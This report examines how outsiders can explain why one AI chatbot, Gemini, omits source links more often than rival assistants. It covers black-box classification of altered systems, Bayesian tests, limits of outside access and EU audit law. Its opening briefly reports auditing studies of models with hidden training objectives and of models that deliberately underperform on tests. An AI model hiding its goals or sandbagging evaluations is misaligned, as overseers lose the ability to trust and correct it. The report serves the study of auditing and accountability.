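AuditBench builds on *auditing games*, in which teams of people look for something researchers have hidden in a model. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective that a model had learned in training, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another study, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Holding back is especially hard to detect from outside because a weak answer looks the same whether or not the model could have done better.

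The success rates in AuditBench measure how often an agent found a habit. The agent never had to say where the habit came from, and the answer would always have been additional training. An investigator of a vendor gap starts with the failure already identified and measured, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often investigators find the cause.

One result does suggest that a model's outputs can carry traces of how it was trained. Text completion with a helper model found more than 80% of the habits that models had learned from documents, and far fewer of those learned from conversations. Documents are raw text, so it makes sense that raw text would bring such habits out. An investigator could perhaps infer the kind of training from which tool works, but AuditBench did not test this.

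### Classifying altered systems from their answers

Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, come closer to identifying causes. They altered systems through fine-tuning (a small amount of additional training), the system prompt or the documents available for retrieval, then tried to recognise the altered systems from their answers alone.

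Each kind of alteration had its own experiment and yes-or-no question. The first used 100 versions of a small model, half of which were trained on some examples about politics. The second used 100 system prompts for another model, half of which contained a sentence favouring natural, time-tested approaches. The third used 120 chatbots for an invented company, half of which could read confidential files on its finances or staff.

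The method has four steps:

1. The tester puts the same questions to every system in the collection.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
3. For each pair of systems, the tester adds up the differences between their answers. These distances place every system as a point on a kind of map, where systems that answer alike lie close together.
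4. A program learns from systems whose status is known which regions of the map belong to altered systems. It then classifies a new system by its position.

The results below come from questions chosen to bring out the difference, such as requests for advice in the second experiment. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the program had to decide | 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions |
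|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on politics? | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Does the system prompt contain the biased sentence? | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| Can the chatbot read confidential files? | 83% | 99% | 100% |

These are good results for a change as small as one sentence in a hidden prompt. Even questions with no obvious connection to the change did better than chance, though worse than the chosen questions.

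Helm and colleagues also show why asking more questions helps. Suppose a fraction ρ of the available questions reveals no difference between the two groups. If a tester picks m questions at random, the chance that none of them reveals a difference is ρᵐ. In the experiment with confidential files, the estimate for ρ was 0.69, so ten random questions would all fail to reveal a difference only about 2% of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.024). When several independent differences matter, the tester adds up the chances of missing each one.

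The number of systems whose status is already known also limits how far the error can fall. In simulations with too few of these systems to learn from, asking more questions stopped reducing the error after a certain point.

The main obstacle to using the method on a commercial product is that it needs examples whose status is already known. The program in these experiments learned from about 70 or more systems whose status the researchers knew because they had built them. An outsider has no set of Geminis known to omit links because of their instructions, or another set known to omit them because of their training. The researchers also did not test whether the program could tell which of the three kinds of alteration a system had, which is what someone trying to explain a gap between vendors most wants to know.

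An outsider could build a substitute collection from a model with public weights. Some versions would omit links because the system prompt discouraged them, some because of fine-tuning, and some because the search returned nothing useful. A program might learn to tell these groups apart. But the theory assumes that the new system comes from the same population as the known ones, and Gemini would differ from all of them in many ways unrelated to links. The program would still put Gemini in one of the groups, but that group might not reflect the real cause.

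The same collection would be more useful for testing investigators. Researchers could hide the labels, give people or AI agents ordinary chat access to each version, and ask them which layer caused the missing links. The results would directly measure how often investigators can identify the right layer from black-box evidence when every system fails in the same way.

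## How far an outside explanation can go

A gap between vendors can be evidence that the weaker system could do better, even if nobody finds the cause. If ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity usually link to their sources, Google could probably get Gemini to do the same.

### Whether the failure is avoidable

Strauss and colleagues argue this way about credit for web pages. Their citation scores varied widely between models on identical queries, so they attribute the differences to design choices rather than technical limits. Those scores are weak evidence, but the same argument works with a simple count of missing links, even without a theory of why they are missing.

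About 59 of the BBC's 237 answers came from Gemini, and only one of the 237 lacked a direct link. So Google's model, search and interface could supply links almost every time under some conditions, though this may be harder for Georgian or Finnish news.

A rival may avoid one type of failure by committing another. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates on record, presumably because it declines most questions. This shows that a larger model could decline more often, but not that it could do so without losing any correct answers. A tester can check for such a tradeoff by measuring the other types of failure on the same questions.

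In the broadcasters' test, the rivals' better sourcing did not come with many more refusals. The four assistants declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, so even if one rival had made all 17 refusals, they would be about 2% of its answers. All three rivals did have significant accuracy problems more often than Gemini (20% for ChatGPT against 14% for Gemini), perhaps because a model that draws on more pages has more facts to mix up. But the 6-point difference between ChatGPT and Gemini could be chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points after allowing for clustering. Even if the difference is real and comes from whatever gives ChatGPT its 48-point advantage in sourcing, ChatGPT still does better overall unless an accuracy problem is more than eight times as bad as a sourcing problem.

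The rivals may also have worked under easier conditions, because publishers don't give every vendor the same access. Courts and regulators are changing the terms of that access. In September 2025 a US federal judge declined to require Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI products, according to Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*. In June 2026 Britain's competition authority did require Google to let publishers opt out of the AI summaries in its search engine, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. The EU is making Google share search data with rival search engines and AI chatbots at cost-based prices, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*.

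In the American and EU cases, Google starts with an advantage over its rivals. A shortage of pages or search data is therefore a weak explanation for Gemini's failures, especially since many of the broadcasters had lifted their blocks before the test. It would better explain failures by a small company with no search engine of its own.

Outsiders know much less about costs and users. Adding a search to each answer costs a vendor more in total if it has many free users, and those users may prefer short answers without links. A tester can partly check the cost explanation by comparing the free and paid versions. If paid Gemini linked as reliably as its rivals, saving money would become a plausible reason for the free version's failures. The vendor could still avoid those failures by spending more, and a fair report would mention that expense.

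### Too few vendors, too many differences

One good counterexample is enough to suggest that a failure is avoidable. Finding the cause by comparing vendors is much harder, because vendors differ in many ways.

Suppose an investigator lists 40 yes-or-no design choices, such as whether the system prompt mentions links, and each of the four vendors made each choice by tossing a coin. The chance that Gemini differs from all three rivals on any one choice is (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. About five of the 40 choices would then match the pattern of failures, even if none of them had any effect on links. If a sixth choice were the real cause, the investigator couldn't distinguish it from the other five by the pattern alone.

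If there were ten vendors and only one failed, each choice would have a (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512, chance of matching by coincidence, so the investigator would expect fewer than 0.1 false matches among the 40 choices. But the market doesn't contain ten independent vendors with comparable products. Even the four in the broadcasters' test were not fully independent, since Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models.

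Comparing versions of one vendor's system is more informative because most of the 40 choices stay the same. Strauss and colleagues used LMArena data that included two versions of an OpenAI search model, which differed only in whether the request included the user's country. Other pairs differed in how much web content the search passed to the model. If the two versions in such a pair have different rates of missing links, the cause is either that setting or chance.

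A cause found within one vendor's system may still not explain the gap between vendors. Suppose giving Gemini more reasoning time cuts its rate of missing links from 42% to 20%. If ChatGPT reasons just as briefly by default and supplies links anyway, reasoning time affects Gemini but does not explain why Gemini does worse than ChatGPT. To explain the gap, a setting has to affect the failure and also differ between the two vendors. Outsiders can often test whether a setting affects the failure, but they may need information that only the vendors have to learn whether the defaults differ.

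### Weighing one explanation against another

Bayes' rule gives a way to update a comparison between two explanations after a test:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The *prior odds* are the probability of the first explanation divided by the probability of the second before the test, and the *posterior odds* are the same ratio after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the test's result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

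An answer might have no links because the system did not search, or because it searched but did not display them. If an investigator considers these two explanations equally probable, the prior odds are 1 to 1.

Repeating the original questions and counting the missing links again would not help the investigator distinguish between the two explanations. Missing links are equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1. A hundred repetitions would give a much more precise failure rate but leave the odds unchanged.

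A better test asks for something that the system can only know from a page published that day, such as the exact number of passengers in an airport's new monthly report. A system that did not search has perhaps a 2% chance of guessing the number. One that searched has perhaps an 80% chance of finding it. If the answer again has no link, these are the possible results:

| Answer | Probability if it did not search | Probability if it searched but hid the links | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability that it did not search |
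|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right number | 2% | 80% | 0.025 | 2% |
| Wrong number or none | 98% | 20% | 4.9 | 83% |

A right number is much stronger evidence that the system searched than a wrong number is that it didn't, because a search can fail, while a guess is very unlikely to be right. This holds only if the answer is hard to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a system that did not search would be right half the time, so a right answer would only lower the probability that it did not search from 50% to 38%.

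The investigator can estimate the 2% and the 80% by putting the same questions through the vendor's API with search off and then on, although the API's search may differ from the product's. Prior odds can also come from data. In the LMArena logs, 817 of Gemini's uncited answers had no page visits and 1,381 had at least one, which gives odds of about 0.6 to 1 in favour of "did not search". Without such data, it helps to try several prior odds. Someone who began at 10 to 1 in favour of "did not search" would put its probability at 20% after one right number, and below 1% after a second on an unrelated question.

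One weakness of this test is that a question about today's news may itself cause the system to search. A system that looks up this morning's passenger figures might still answer from memory when someone asks whether Türkiye is in the EU. The ideal question looks like general knowledge but has a new answer. "Who is the Pope?" was such a question in the broadcasters' test, which began 16 days after the election of Leo XIV. A model whose training had ended earlier could not have learned his name from its training data, so a right answer without a link would have pointed to a hidden search. (It could also have come from a system prompt that listed recent events.)

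The odds also cover only the explanations that the investigator thought of. If the product shows its sources in a side panel that the tester never opened, both explanations are wrong, even if the odds strongly favor one of them.

### Explanations that predict the same answers

Two explanations are *observationally equivalent* if they predict the same outputs for every test an outsider can run. The likelihood ratio between them is then always 1, so more outside testing can't tell them apart.

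Whether an outsider can tell two explanations apart depends on what they have access to. Suppose Gemini finds a news article and the answer appears without a link. The model may have failed to cite the article, or it may have cited the article and the interface dropped the link. The chat window looks the same in both cases, but the model's raw output for that answer would show which one happened.

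*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented case to show how access limits what an investigator can explain. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause could be tampered training data, a corrupted document the assistant retrieves, instructions someone slipped into its input, or a model update. The model's developer can link the behaviour to particular training examples. The financial firm has no access to the training data, but it can replay its records and show that the document alone doesn't produce the behaviour. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the assistant behaves badly, but not whether the model or its input is to blame.

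Causes can also work together. Suppose a tester can combine two vendors' models with a hidden instruction to keep answers short, and finds these rates of missing links:

| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor A's model | 40% | 12% |
| Vendor B's model | 11% | 9% |

Removing the instruction from A's system lowers its failure rate by 28 percentage points. Replacing A's model with B's lowers it by 29, and making both changes lowers it by only 31. Removing the instruction alone therefore achieves 90% of the combined reduction, and replacing the model alone achieves 94%. Both percentages are correct, and they add up to more than 100% because most of the failures need both causes. The tester should report all four failure rates instead of assigning each cause a percentage of the blame.

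Wang and colleagues found an interaction of this kind, in which the effect of switching models depended on the product around them. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.1 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API, but 0.7 points lower in the Claude product. Neumann and Singh add that the interacting causes may belong to different organisations. For example, a publisher might block a vendor's crawler, and the vendor's model might then answer from memory when it could have declined. The missing link would result from both the block and the model's answer.

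### Asking the model why it failed

A model will usually explain its own mistakes if asked. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such explanations, points out that language models lack access to the internal processes that produce their outputs. A model in a chatbot has even less information about the product around it. If the interface removes a link after the model has finished writing, the model cannot observe that.

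Models' explanations of their own behavior do contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether these explanations helped other models predict how the first models would behave on altered questions. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were badly misleading. In a question about whether to swerve to avoid pedestrians, one model's explanation no longer matched its choice when researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

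It is also hard to recognise a good explanation by how it reads. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could suggest changes to a text that would reverse their own decisions. Larger models did this more successfully. One prompting method made the suggested changes look more like human reasoning, but they reversed the decision less often.

An investigator can still use a model's explanation of its own behavior as a hypothesis. Gemini's explanation to NOS was that Türkiye's relationship to the EU was too well known to need a source. If that was the reason, Gemini should give fewer links for famous facts than for obscure ones. A tester could ask about 30 of each and compare how often Gemini gives links. If the rates were about the same, the explanation would be wrong.

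### Choice, trade-off, neglect or bug

A failure that lasts for months may be something the vendor chose, a side effect it accepted, a known problem it was slow to fix, or a bug nobody has found. Outsiders can't tell which from the system's answers alone.

Timing can help outsiders a little. The BBC published its first study, in which Gemini had the most sourcing problems, more than three months before the broadcasters began the second. Google almost certainly knew about the problem by then, but it may have accepted the failure, given it a low priority, or tried and failed to fix it.

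A motive sometimes predicts a pattern that outsiders can look for. If OpenAI steered ChatGPT away from publishers that sue the company, ChatGPT should cite a publisher less often after it sues, while rival assistants should cite that publisher about as often as before. Testing this requires dated answers from before the lawsuit. Even a clear drop could mean that OpenAI's lawyers had removed the publisher's pages as a precaution, which would be deliberate but not retaliation.

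A benefit to the vendor is weaker evidence that a failure is deliberate. Leaving out links may keep users in the product and save screen space, but a company can benefit from a bug it doesn't know about.

Internal records are much better evidence. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that training details can help trace a problem to deliberate choices, and that internal test reports show how a developer responded to what it found. For example, an internal report that measured missing links before a release would show that the vendor knew about them, and a written decision to release anyway would show that it accepted them.

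### Wording a finding

A finding should claim only as much as the evidence supports. These wordings go from the easiest to support to the hardest:

| Wording | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| "On these questions, in May and June 2025, Gemini left out direct links more often than ChatGPT." | Identical questions, a stated counting rule and a margin of error that allows for clustering |
| "Gemini leaves out links more often than ChatGPT." | The same result on new questions, on later dates and without a request for a named publisher |
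| "Google could probably make this failure rarer." | A comparable system that avoids it without doing much worse in other ways |
| "A fault after the search is more likely than a skipped search." | A test result that is much more probable under one explanation, with the probabilities stated |
| "This setting affects how often Gemini leaves out links." | Runs in random order that differ only in that setting |
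| "This setting explains most of the gap." | Proof that the vendors use different settings, and a much smaller gap when both use the same one |
| "The interface drops links that the model supplied." | Records of the same answers before and after they reach the interface |
| "Google knew about the failure and accepted it." | Dated internal documents or testimony |

Saying that a result is "consistent with" an explanation may mean little, because a result that is equally likely under two explanations (a likelihood ratio of 1) is consistent with both. A positive identity test is also not enough to show that a vendor has secretly swapped its model, because a hidden instruction alone can produce a positive result.

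Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest grading each claim by the investigator's access. In their invented case, the model maker's claim about its training data gets high confidence, the financial firm's account of its own system medium, and the regulator's findings low. Grading by access is too coarse for explaining gaps between vendors, because an outsider who switches a visible setting on and off in random order can be very confident about its effect. But they have a good reason for the regulator's low grade. The model has changed since the incident, so the regulator can't repeat the test.

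### Records that would settle more

A complete search record would answer many of the questions about missing links. Strauss and colleagues want every API to return a standard record of the query, the pages found, their ranking and the citations, with a fixed identifier for each page. They say existing monitoring software can produce one. The record would have to list every page the system found, because the filtered logs that some APIs return make a vendor look better at citing sources than it is.

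Dated system prompts would let a tester compare failure rates before and after the instructions changed. Version identifiers would show whether two answers came from the same system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun go further and call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, time-stamped record linking an answer to the exact model, settings, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. There is no standard way to provide such a record yet.

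Some of these records disappear unless the vendor saves them at the time. The text a system assembles for the model, including the system prompt and search results, is usually lost once the request is over. If a vendor grants access six months after a complaint, the records needed to explain a particular answer may already be gone.

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. With only black-box access, an outsider can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and the results depend on which questions the outsider thought to ask. Such tests can show that a failure happens, but not that it never does. Access to a model's internals can sometimes give better evidence that a failure is absent. For instance, if nothing in the model's internal state distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be good evidence that it doesn't flatter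 the two groups differently.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also recommends *outside-the-box* access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. This would often help explain a gap between vendors more than the weights would. Gemini's weights would not reveal a fault in its interface, but a log of changes to the product might. AuditBench also gives some reason not to expect too much from internal access, since its best tools for finding planted habits needed only inputs and outputs.

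*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system and carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, because documents describe the system the vendor meant to build, and an auditor also needs the system's own answers to check whether that is what users get.

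*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine confidential information and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do. It describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The top two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The paper also proposes that an audit's conclusions expire when the system changes, which matters for chatbots that vendors update every few weeks. The proposal focuses on safety and security, so an auditor with this access might never look into missing links.

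Vendors have several reasons to withhold information, and Casper and colleagues list the risks of leaks, damage to the company's reputation and legal liability. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential. Some of these concerns are serious, because stolen weights could enable misuse and search records can reveal what users asked. These concerns are much less convincing for version numbers and the dates of prompt changes, which a vendor could publish without revealing the prompts.

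Auditors could examine more sensitive material without it leaving the company. They could run their analyses on the vendor's servers without copying the weights, develop tests on a mock version of the model for the vendor to run on the real one, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities.

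### What European law requires in late 2026

Two EU laws give regulators, and to some extent researchers, a right to information about AI systems. The AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document relevant information, adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The article does not list search records, system prompts or version identifiers among the things companies must publish.

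The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models and obtain access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in Chinese. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

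These powers help outsiders only indirectly. Anyone can submit a complaint, but the documents go to the AI Office. The office also has limited capacity, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Act also requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A chatbot that answers news questions without links would probably not count as high-risk.

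The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offers researchers more. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The duties include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers vetted by the authorities. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT cites its sources, because the law names media pluralism as something at risk. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access as a vetted researcher to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm news sites.

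Researchers who have not been vetted have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. They could collect most of it themselves, but a legal right would still help, since Wang and colleagues warn that vendors' terms of service may forbid automated collection. Wang and colleagues also note that data supplied by other platforms has not always matched what users see, so researchers should compare what OpenAI provides with answers they have saved themselves.

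The law may not cover the failures described here. ChatGPT's designation rests on its search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled how far the duties extend to the rest of the chatbot, which includes answers that lack links because ChatGPT never searched. Gemini's position is even less clear. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk from September 2026, lists the designated search engines as Google, Bing and ChatGPT. Unless the Commission treats the Gemini app as part of Google's search engine, researchers can request data on Google's AI Overviews but not on the app in which the broadcasters found the 72%.
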